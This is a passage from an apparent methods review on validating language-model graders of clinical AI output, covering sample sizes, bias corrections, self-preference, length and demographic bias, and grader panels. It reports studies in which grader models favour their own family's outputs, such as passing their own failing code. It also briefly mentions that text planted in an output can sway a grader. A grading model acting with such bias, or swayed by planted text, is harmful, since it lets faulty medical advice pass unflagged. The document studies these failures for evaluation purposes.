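Claude's interval includes 1, so an ordinary test would have found no significant difference, which a less careful paper could have presented as a success. But the interval also includes 0.71, well outside the margin. More data might have shown that Claude was equivalent or that it was too harsh.

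The equivalence margin should be based on the decision the grades will inform. In the Mayo Clinic study, the grader's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was just over one percentage point below the physicians' estimate. If all 1,285 exchanges are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 points above the physicians' estimate to 2.6 points below it. The grader would count as equivalent to the physicians with a margin of 3 points, but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of 2. A hospital monitoring for a 10-point fall in accuracy could accept either margin.

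Showing that a model grader gives the same average score as human graders supports using it only to estimate that average. A hospital that wants to use the grader to stop individual harmful replies has to test how often it misses them.

### How many harmful outputs a study needs

To test a grader's miss rate, the experts need outputs they know are harmful. If a grader misses 5% of such outputs, the chance that it catches all of n is 0.95 to the power n. This chance is 0.051 for 58 outputs and 0.0485 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that brings it below 5%. If a grader catches all 59, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the grader's miss rate is below 5%.

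If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of about 2,950 outputs will contain 59 harmful ones on average. At ten minutes per output, one physician would need about 490 hours to review them all. A sample of that size would still contain fewer than 59 harmful outputs nearly half the time. To be 95% sure of getting at least 59, the hospital would need to sample about 3,600 outputs.

A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good graders. A grader with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59. A larger study can allow a few misses and still support the same claim.

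| Misses allowed | Harmful outputs needed | Random sample if 2% are harmful | Chance that a grader with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 7,650 | 93% |

The hospital must choose a row before the test. If it starts with 59 harmful outputs, sees one miss and then extends the study to 93, the calculation no longer holds. The calculation is valid only if the outputs are independent, so 59 harmful outputs from ten patients would support a weaker claim than 59 from 59 patients. For a limit of 1% instead of 5%, the smallest study needs 299 harmful outputs and no misses.

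Having experts read every flagged output and only a sample of the rest saves time, but it can leave the grader's miss rate uncertain. Suppose a grader flags 400 of 10,000 summaries and experts confirm that 180 of these are harmful. They also read 1,000 of the 9,600 unflagged summaries and find none harmful. The harm rate among unflagged summaries could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 29 harmful summaries. The grader could therefore have missed up to 29 of 209 harmful summaries, or 14%.

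### Planted errors

By planting errors, researchers can avoid most of the reading needed to find harmful outputs. They take summaries that experts have checked and change a dose, delete an allergy or move a tumour from the left lung to the right. This produces as many harmful outputs as they want, each with a known error in a known place. They can also use the unaltered summaries to test for false alarms.

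Errors planted to test a grader may be easier to catch than real ones. A person who changes a dose in one sentence often leaves the rest of the summary unchanged, so the text contradicts itself. A language model that misreads the dose may make the rest of the summary consistent with its mistake. People also plant the errors they can think of, and the grader's prompt often lists the same ones.

Shared gaps in knowledge may matter even more. A grader may lack the same knowledge as the graded model and so miss the model's own errors. Errors planted by a pharmacist are not especially likely to involve that missing knowledge, so a test that used them would make the grader look safer than it is.

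A sensible study would therefore use planted errors to find weaknesses and real errors to estimate the miss rate. The errors in the Essen letters are useful despite their small number because they were real. A hospital can collect real errors from incident reports, earlier reviews and pilot projects, although these sources over-represent errors that somebody noticed. The study should report the two detection rates separately. If a grader catches 58 of 59 planted errors but only 24 of 30 real ones, the second rate is the better guide to its performance in practice.

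Planted errors also can't show how common errors are, because the researchers decide how many to plant. To estimate the harm rate, a hospital has to use outputs from ordinary practice.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's own errors

The share of summaries that a grader flags as harmful is usually a poor estimate of the share that are harmful. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 summaries are harmful and a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful summaries and 196 of the 980 harmless ones. It therefore flags 21.4% of the summaries, more than ten times the true rate of 2%.

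Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, works backwards from the flagged rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.214 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.014/0.70, or 2.0%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula for graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. In their simulations, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

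When harm is rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. The same flagged rate gives a true rate of 0.6% if the specificity is 0.79 instead of 0.80, and 3.4% if it is 0.81. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, experts would have to label about 6,100 harmless summaries. If they labeled that many randomly chosen summaries instead, they could estimate the harm rate directly to within about 0.4 percentage points, without using the grader.

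Lee and colleagues work out when a grader is worth using by comparing two uses for the same number of expert labels, measuring the grader's error rates or estimating the share of faulty outputs directly. If half of the outputs are faulty and the grader's sensitivity equals its specificity, the grader helps once both exceed about 85%. By the same formula, at a harm rate of 2% both would have to exceed about 98%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

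A hospital may only want to know whether a model's harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that keeps the chance of approving an unsafe model at a chosen level, such as 5%. The test converts the harm limit into the rate at which the grader would flag outputs, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty about the grader. With the sensitivity and specificity above, a harm limit of 5% corresponds to a flagged rate of 23.5%. With 10,000 grades and 500 expert labels, the model passes only if the grader flags fewer than about 20.5% of outputs. This is equivalent to an estimated harm rate below 1%, so a model with a true rate of 2% would usually fail. The 500 expert labels alone would work better for such a model. If experts found 10 harmful outputs among the 500, the upper confidence limit on the harm rate would be about 3.4%, which is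 below the 5% limit.

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this assumption can fail when researchers measure the error rates on one model and apply them to another. On biology questions from a difficult general benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the corrected ones put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded a tie. The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did somewhat better with Qwen's. A hospital that replaces the model being graded should therefore measure the grader's error rates on the new model before comparing it with the old one.

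### Combining a few expert labels with many grades

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many grades with few expert labels. It takes the grader's average over all outputs and subtracts the grader's average error, which researchers measure on a random sample that experts have also labelled:

estimated rate = flagged rate on all outputs − (flagged rate − experts' rate on the labelled sample)

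Suppose the grader flags 21.4% of 10,000 summaries as harmful. In a random sample of 500, it flags 22.0%, but experts find that only 2.2% are harmful. The grader therefore overestimates the harm rate in the sample by 19.8 points, and subtracting this from 21.4% gives an estimated harm rate of 1.6% for all 10,000. The researchers don't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity to calculate this estimate.

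The basic version gives the grades full weight even when they carry little information. A tuned version starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it by only a fraction of the difference between the grader's two flagged rates. If the grader is uninformative, the fraction falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the experts' rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic version is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples.

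The table shows the results of their formulas with 10,000 grades and expert labels on a random sample of 500 replies. One column uses the hypothetical grader above, and the other uses the error rates from the Mayo Clinic study, where 28% of replies were faulty.

| Method | Margin of error when 2% are harmful (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80) | Margin of error when 28% are faulty (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) |
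|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.2 points | ±3.9 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±5.1 points | ±2.8 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points | ±2.4 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.2 points | ±2.3 points |

When faults are common and the grader is good, the tuned method makes 500 expert labels as informative as about 1,500. But when harm is rare, adding 10,000 grades makes those 500 labels only as informative as about 530. A hospital could still use the same grader to pick out summaries to check, but its estimate of how often patients are at risk would come almost entirely from the experts' labels.

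Researchers can predict the benefit from the correlation between grades and expert labels. If r is the correlation, the labelled outputs are worth:

effective labels = expert labels ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − labelled share of all outputs))

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a grader for this purpose only if r² is at least 0.4. At 0.4, each expert label is as informative as about one and a half labels without the grader. Below 0.2, the grader is not worth using. The invented grader has an r² of 0.06, and the Mayo Clinic grader has an r² of 0.70. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each group under comparison. That may be enough to compare average scores, but if 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 30 would probably contain no harmful ones.

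*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, as summarised in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), shows that, in theory, such methods can at most halve the number of expert labels needed if the grader is only as accurate as the model it grades. Hospitals that grade the newest models with models of similar ability should therefore expect modest savings in expert labelling.

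A correction is needed even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that did not differ and counted how often the raw grades showed a significant difference. On rating scales, these false findings were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that many papers call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk, but in one case with strong bias, false findings still occurred 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81, instead of the intended 5%. A likely reason is that consistent grades contain little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group looks significant.

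The choice of method also depends on how the hospital collected its labels. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. The estimate will be wrong if experts labelled mostly suspicious summaries, or if the labels come from last year, when errors were more common. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity correction still works when the harm rate differs between the labelled set and current practice, as long as the grader's error rates have not changed. The correction is therefore the better choice when researchers have added harmful cases to the test set. However, planted errors that are too easy to detect would inflate the sensitivity and make the corrected harm rate too low.

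Fiedler and Arawjo both publish checklists of what a study should report. Between them, the checklists include the exact model version and prompt, how the researchers chose the outputs for labelling, the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the correction method, with intervals that include the uncertainty in both the expert labels and the grades. Most of the evidence for the correction methods comes from simulations and general benchmarks, and the methods all treat the experts' labels as correct. The intervals in the table would therefore be too narrow for a panel like the three psychiatrists, who disagreed so much with one another.

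## Which biases have to be tested, and how?

A grader is biased if its scores depend on something that should not matter, such as which of two answers comes first or which company's model wrote the text. Bias doesn't average out as random errors do, so collecting more grades only makes a wrong result look more certain. Few researchers check for bias. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that, of the 49 studies behind MedJUDGE, three tested for the effect of answer order, one for the effect of answer length, and two for self-preference (a grader's tendency to overrate its own model family).

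### Five graders and six clinicians in Rwanda

In their Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues measured several biases in the same graders and in the clinicians. The study used about 3,000 answers from five language models and local clinicians to 524 of the community health workers' questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda.

Six general practitioners from Butaro District Hospital scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm, fit with local conditions and potential for demographic bias. They worked in two teams of three. Two members scored each answer separately, and the third helped them settle differences of more than one point. The five graders received the same rubric, four examples of human scores, and an instruction not to let an answer's length or phrasing influence them.

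Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight of the 11 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

| Rater | Criteria matched (of 11) | Longer answers (odds ratio) | Own family's answers (odds ratio) | Extra error in Kinyarwanda (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 1.20 | 2.65 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 2.57 | – | 0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 0.12 |
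| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3.38 | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 1.98 | 1.05 | −0.13 |

The length column gives the odds ratio for a higher score when an answer is one standard deviation longer. The next column compares answers from the rater's own family with all other answers. For clinicians, the "family" is other clinicians. Claude has no figure in that column because none of the answers came from a Claude model.

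Three graders favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did, despite the instruction. All except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content, the criterion on which a padded answer should lose points.

Clinicians favoured other clinicians' answers more strongly than any model grader favoured answers from its own model family. This may be bias, but the local clinicians' answers may also have suited Rwandan practice better, and the odds ratio can't separate these two explanations.

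The graders did worst on demographic bias. Almost all of them gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw potential for bias in some answers. The graders did not fail in the same way on the related criterion of understanding local context.

Agreement was also higher among the graders (mean kappa 0.53) than among the clinicians (0.32) or between graders and clinicians (0.22). Checking one grader against another would therefore have made both seem more reliable than they were.

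All five models were used with one simple prompt, and several already have successors. Williams and colleagues suggest that adding Rwandan guidelines to the prompt might narrow the gap.

### Answer order and scoring format

In pairwise grading, the grader receives both answers in one text, so their order is part of its input. Testing for position bias means grading every pair twice, once in each order.

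In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of answer order with four older families of open models on general questions. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when Gemma 2 was the grader. Random variation alone can't explain rates this high. If order has no effect and a grader picks a given answer with probability p, two runs produce different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Pakull and colleagues also found substantial order bias in their graders at Essen. If a hospital always puts its current model's summary first, a better replacement could lose because of its position.

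Order can also matter in pointwise grading when the grader scores several criteria in one reply. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that one such score can pull the others towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* reports what may be a related problem. Its graders' scores for 80 summaries correlated at 0.87 with experts' scores on the same criterion, but also at 0.85 with experts' scores on the other criteria. The experts' own criteria may have overlapped, but such graders could easily give a well-written summary a high score for accuracy as well. Researchers can test for this by changing the order of the criteria or asking for each score in a separate request.

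Graders tend to use some parts of a scale more than others, so the scoring format can affect the results. Researchers can test for this by having the grader score the same outputs on two scales, then converting both sets of scores to a range from 0 to 1. A 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 becomes 0.75, and a 7 on a scale of 1 to 10 becomes 0.67. Part of that gap is rounding, since a five-point scale has no value between 0.50 and 0.75, so researchers should compare averages over many outputs. If the averages still differ, a pass mark that clinicians set on one scale may pass weaker outputs when applied to the other.

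### Self-preference

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model's own answers may be the best. Researchers can control for this by having different models grade the same answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did so with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing the models' names. The measure for each answer was:

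self-preference = average rank from the seven other graders − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best. If the other graders rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's self-preference is 3 places.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94, and smallest for the smaller Qwen model, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 was almost the largest it could have been, because the other graders ranked its answers about second and putting itself first every time would have given a gap of only about 1.

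A test for self-preference can give opposite results for scores and ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5, perhaps because it scores everything strictly. A hospital should therefore test for self-preference in the format it plans to use, whether scoring or ranking.

Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers in this study, so when a model scored its own answer higher than other models did, its score may have been the more accurate one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using programming tasks, where software can check the right verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model.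 Comparing only outputs of similar difficulty lowered the ratio but in most cases did not eliminate the bias.

The same study found that GPT-5 raised its own HealthBench score by more than 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11. The Llama graders showed no clear self-preference on HealthBench. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference was a majority vote of five models rather than physicians' verdicts. Self-preference was stronger on criteria with negative points and on those about emergency referrals. A grader with this bias could miss that an answer from its own model family fails to tell a patient with chest pain to go to hospital.

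Researchers disagree about why graders favour text from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that each word fragment in such text was about twice as predictable to the grader as one in text from another family. Adjusting for this removed 61% of the family effect. Stureborg and colleagues had found in 2024 that graders prefer predictable text. But Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was only weakly linked to predictability, and more clearly linked to a model's ability to recognise its own output. Estimates of the bias also depend on how it is measured. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in earlier studies and estimate that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

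A hospital with clinicians' scores can run a simpler test. It subtracts the clinicians' score from the grader's score for each output, then averages the differences for each model family. If the grader scores its own family 0.4 points too high and other families 0.1 points too high, its self-preference is the difference, 0.3 points. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual medical benchmark, used a GPT model to grade another GPT model and made a similar check by calculating the grader's agreement with people separately for each model family.

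MedJUDGE suggests a different test, in which researchers attribute the same text to different models. This would miss most of the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured. On 200 of their questions, average self-preference was 1.24 places with the models' names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. A grader could therefore pass MedJUDGE's test because labels don't affect its rankings, yet still rank its own answers three places too high.

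The choice of grader also matters for published benchmarks. OpenAI's models were graders in 90 of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed. Ansari and colleagues tested eight models for self-preference and found it strongest in the two from OpenAI.

### Length and model-written text

A longer answer gives a grader more material that might satisfy a criterion, whether or not the extra text helps the reader. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in rank and 0.59 points in score. The study compared answers to the same question, but the longer answers may still have contained more useful advice.

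To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers can add sentences to an answer that repeat what it already says, which should leave the score the same or lower it. They can also compare the grader's scores for long and short answers that clinicians rated equally good, or report results separately by whether a model's answer was the longer or the shorter one. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports its results separately in this way. A hospital that uses a length-biased grader to choose a summarising model may end up with summaries too long for doctors to find a patient's allergy.

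Graders may also prefer text written by any language model to text written by people. Pakull and colleagues found this preference in their German audit, and *The Unreliable Judges* found it in a comparison of six models with 71 human experts. Neither the models nor the experts could reliably tell who had written an answer, so the graders were probably responding to features of the text rather than its authorship. Ansari and colleagues reported that length and wording explained much of this preference, and that long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions.

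The Rwandan clinicians favoured human text, but people don't always do so. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, raters gave a language model's answers higher quality scores than clinicians' answers. The two sets of answers also differed markedly in length, so it's unclear whether content, style or length explains the difference in scores.

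A better test is to have a language model rewrite clinicians' summaries at the same length, and have a clinician check that no facts have changed. If the grader scores the rewritten versions higher, it is biased toward the model's style. This bias matters most when a hospital is deciding whether a model can take over a task from its staff, because it can make a worse model look as good as the clinicians.

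### A demographic test

The usual test for demographic bias is to give the grader two cases that differ only in the patient's stated group. Young and Matthews (2026) describe a careful version of this test in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, although they tested models that answered clinical questions, not graders. They identified patients either by an explicit label or by a name, and kept every other word of the case the same. They used at least two names per group, because a single name may affect a model for reasons unrelated to race or sex. They also measured how often the models changed their answers when the case stayed the same.

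Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its grader is equally strict about pain relief for Black and white patients. It writes 200 cases of severe acute pain, such as pain from a broken thigh bone, each with an answer that recommends only paracetamol. Clinicians confirm that the answer is inadequate for every patient. The model then grades each case twice, once with the patient described as Black and once as white, and should fail the answer both times.

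| Grader's verdicts on the same inadequate answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Fails it for both patients | 170 |
| Passes it for both patients | 12 |
| Passes it only for the Black patient | 14 |
| Passes it only for the white patient | 4 |

The grader misses the inadequate treatment in 26 of 200 cases (13%) when the patient is Black and in 16 (8%) when the patient is white. Its verdict differs between the two versions in 18 cases, but this is little evidence of bias on its own, because the verdict might change in 12 cases even if the hospital ran identical cases twice.

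The direction of the changes is better evidence: 14 go one way and 4 go the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. If the hospital used this grader to check advice, Black patients would be more likely to receive inadequate pain relief without the grader alerting anyone.

A difference that would occur by chance 3% of the time is weaker evidence if the hospital has also tested ten other groups. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. If there were no real differences, about 70 of these would still be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold. No differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, but they caution that their results for opioid decisions were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

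The test also requires cases in which the patient's group should not affect the answer. Abdominal pain in a 30-year-old would be an unsuitable case, for example, because changing the patient from a man to a woman makes pregnancy possible, and a different verdict might then be correct.

### Why noticing bias needs a separate test

A grader can score answers consistently across patient groups and still miss bias in them. A grader that gives every answer a perfect score for demographic bias, as the Rwandan graders nearly did, will pass any test that changes only the patient's group, because its score never changes. Conversely, a grader might flag a racist remark but still rate weaker treatment as acceptable for Black patients.

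High accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show that a grader can detect bias. In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) had five open models grade 1,080 answers to patients' questions. When judging whether an answer might be biased, the models matched the human label 97% of the time on average. But so few answers had been labelled as biased that a grader that never reported bias could have done just as well. Diekmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether graders would detect bias when it occurs.

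Researchers therefore need to plant biased statements in answers, such as a claim that a patient feels less pain because she is Black. Young and Matthews cite research in which half of a sample of white medical students and trainee doctors endorsed false beliefs of this kind, about biological differences between Black and white people.

Some of the planted statements should appear in answers whose final recommendation is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that assumptions a model adds about a patient's lifestyle or pain can affect how a clinician sees the patient, even if the model's recommendation stays the same. The hospital can calculate the share of biased answers the grader flags and count false alarms on the unaltered answers. As with any other fault, the hospital would need at least 59 biased answers to support a 5% limit on the miss rate.

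Even this test can't reveal every kind of bias. If a model recommends paracetamol for Black patients and morphine for white patients with the same injury, each answer may not look biased on its own. Researchers have to compare the model's answers across matched patients to find such a pattern.

### Language and severity

Models learn from much less text in Kinyarwanda than in English, so they may misread answers that they would grade correctly in English. In the Rwandan study, MedGemma's average error was 0.24 points larger in Kinyarwanda than in English, which exceeded the study's equivalence margin of 0.20 points. MedGemma became more lenient, so a clinic that had validated it only in English would accept more weak answers. GPT-5 became harsher, which would send more good answers for unnecessary review. GPT-OSS's grades were closer to the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda. Because language affected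 these models differently, its effect has to be measured for each grader.

The English and Kinyarwanda samples contained different questions, which may account for some of these changes. A cleaner test would use the same answers in both languages, with bilingual clinicians checking the translations and scoring both versions.

Graders may also fail to separate minor errors from dangerous ones, because a fluent summary with a tenfold overdose can read much like one with a misspelt ward name. If a grader starts from 5 points and deducts one for every error, a summary with three spelling mistakes scores 2, while one whose only error is a fatal dose scores 4. In Diekmann and colleagues' study, the graders' accuracy on the extent of possible harm ranged from 0.41 to 0.91, and some overestimated harm while others underestimated it.

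To test for this, researchers can make several copies of a summary and plant one error of known severity in each. One copy might have the wrong ward, another a missing follow-up appointment, and another a dose ten times too high. The scores should fall as the errors get more serious, and the copy with the dangerous dose should always score below the pass mark.

### Are MedJUDGE's limits sensible?

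The basic bias tests in MedJUDGE cover order, format and length, each with a numerical limit.

| Bias | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Same content in different orders | Under 5% score variance |
| Format | Same content on different scales | Under 5% variance after conversion |
| Length | Correlation of score with length, in samples controlled for quality | Below 0.2 |

These limits have not yet been calibrated. Li, Akhtar and colleagues took them from general research and from error tolerances in clinical quality checks. They advise treating a result of 4% to 6% as a reason to investigate. But they also recommend against using any grader that fails a test, which is strict given that the limits are provisional.

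The 5% limits are hard to apply without knowing what decision the grades will inform. If 5% means 5% of the range, it equals 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 5. A bias of that size may be harmless when a hospital is looking for large quality problems, but not when it is comparing two models whose scores differ by 0.1 points. Pairwise grading produces winners instead of scores, so the share of reversed verdicts would be a clearer measure there.

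The limit for length has a bigger problem, because longer answers may really be better. The limit is a correlation of 0.2, which means that length accounts for 4% of the variation in scores. Converting the Rwandan odds ratios gives rough correlations of 0.10 for the clinicians and GPT-5, 0.46 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. On those figures, Claude would fail MedJUDGE's limit although it matched the clinicians on the most criteria, and GPT-5 would pass although it was too harsh on eight of them. The comparison isn't exact, because MedJUDGE specifies samples controlled for quality. But choosing such samples requires clinicians' scores, and a hospital that has those scores can check whether length affects the grader more than it affects the clinicians.

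Small tests are also inconclusive. With 100 outputs, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.29. To show that the true value is below 0.2, the hospital would need about 370 outputs. It makes sense to treat MedJUDGE's limits as a reason to look more closely, and to base the pass mark on the amount of bias that would change the hospital's decision.

### Reducing bias in a single grader

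The Rwandan results suggest that telling a grader to ignore length is not enough. Other remedies work better, but each has a drawback or solves only part of the problem.

Grading each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the winner changes, prevents a model from winning because of the position of its answer. It also doubles the number of grades and discards information. With this method, Gemma 2 would have picked a consistent winner in only 21% of pairs in the study by Awuni and colleagues. Some of the ties would have hidden real differences in quality, so a hospital that gets many ties should have clinicians judge a sample of them.

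Hiding the name of the graded model is easy but does little to reduce self-preference, which was slightly stronger in Ansari and colleagues' study when the names were hidden.

Length adjustment estimates how much the grader's scores rise with length and subtracts that rise. Subtracting all of it would penalise summaries for including necessary facts. If clinicians' scores rise by 0.1 points when length doubles and the grader's rise by 0.6, the adjustment should subtract only the difference of 0.5 points. Because it corrects for the average effect of length, the adjustment may still be wrong for a summary that is long because the patient has a complicated history.

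Someone can also plant text in an output to sway the grader, so a hospital should test for this wherever outsiders can influence what the grader reads.

A grader can still be biased when it scores models from other families. Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B rated two Llama models 5 to 6 points too high on HealthBench and GPT-5 about 8 points too low, relative to its usual strictness. A hospital comparing models from several companies may also struggle to find a capable grader unrelated to all of them. Some failures occur across families. The five graders in the Rwandan study came from three companies, and virtually none of them flagged demographic bias in any answer.

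## Do several graders make fewer errors than one?

A hospital might hope to reduce errors by combining graders, for example when one is too lenient and another too harsh. Researchers combine graders in two ways. In a panel, which some papers call a jury, several graders answer the same question, and software takes the majority verdict or the average score. A majority verdict is wrong only when most of the graders are wrong. In a sequence, each grader checks something different, such as the facts in a discharge summary, then its medication list, then its wording. If any one of these graders makes a mistake, the sequence contains an error.

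### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three graders each give the wrong verdict on a share p of summaries, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two graders are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 0.15 this is 0.0574 + 0.0034, or about 0.061. In their MedJUDGE paper, Li, Akhtar and colleagues give the same formula but print 0.057, which leaves out the last term. That slip matters much less than the assumption of independence. To relax it, they add an error correlation r, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for graders that always err on the same summaries:

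P(majority wrong, correlated) = P(independent) + r × (p − P(independent))

With r = 0.6, the panel's error rate is about 0.114. The panel makes about a quarter fewer errors than a single grader, compared with 60% fewer if the errors were independent.

This formula is exact if the three graders make identical judgments on 60% of summaries and err independently on the rest. Other patterns of error with the same correlation between each pair of graders can give a majority error anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20. The error is highest when graders tend to err two at a time and outvote the one that is right, so a panel can be worse than its average member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an example in which three leading models judged 300 pairs of answers from a general safety dataset. The models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was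 right only 68% of the time.

The formula also counts a missed danger and a false alarm as equal errors, although their consequences are very different. A hospital can make one less common, and the other more common, by changing how many graders must mark a summary as harmful before it is flagged. The table shows the effect for three graders that each miss 15% of harmful summaries and wrongly mark 15% of sound ones as harmful.

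| Flag the summary if | Missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed, r = 0.6 | False alarms, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any grader objects | 0.3% | 39% | 9% | 24% |
| Two or more object | 6% | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| All three object | 39% | 0.3% | 24% | 9% |

If graders' errors were independent, flagging an output whenever at least one grader flags it would catch almost all faulty outputs. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, this rule lowers the miss rate only from 11% to 9% and more than doubles the false alarms.

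### Graders in sequence

In a sequence of k graders, each is right with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all of them are right with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each grader is wrong 15% of the time, the combined error is 39% for three graders in sequence and 56% for five. Li, Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend using at most three. They also propose limiting the combined error to 30% for their low risk tier, 10% for moderate and 5% for high. Three graders with a 15% error rate would exceed all of these limits. To meet the 5% limit, each of the three would have to be wrong less than 1.7% of the time.

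MedJUDGE says correlation increases this risk, but its own formula implies the opposite. With r = 0.6, the formula gives about 0.19 instead of 0.39. (It is an approximation, and the assumption behind the voting formula gives 0.24.) The figure falls because errors concentrated on the same summaries leave more summaries free of errors. If the three graders always erred together, it would be 0.15, the same as for one grader. A lower figure isn't necessarily safer, because when errors are correlated, a faulty summary that one check misses is more likely to be missed by the others too.

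Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a medication error and the rest are sound. If the graders' errors are independent, the medication grader would miss 3 of the 20, and at least one of the three graders would wrongly flag about 380 of the 980 sound summaries. Most of the 39% are therefore sound summaries that clinicians would check unnecessarily.

The inputs are also rough. The 15% error rate comes from ICCs of 0.82 to 0.93, but an ICC does not measure the share of verdicts that are correct. The 30% limit similarly comes from treating a macro-F1 of 0.73 between physicians as a 27% disagreement rate. Li, Akhtar and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration that needs calibrating on clinical tasks.

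Developers also use sequences to save money, with a cheap grader deciding the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to a stronger one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on nine sets of human-graded texts, including HealthBench answers. The cheap graders were classifiers that return probabilities and no text, and the language models cost at least 16 times as much. The sequences were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader, even when the cutoff for passing cases on was chosen after the results were known. The language models repeated the wrong verdict 96% of the time on the errors that one classifier was most confident about, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

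### How much do graders' errors overlap?

Li, Akhtar and colleagues took their correlation of 0.6 from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 of the models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

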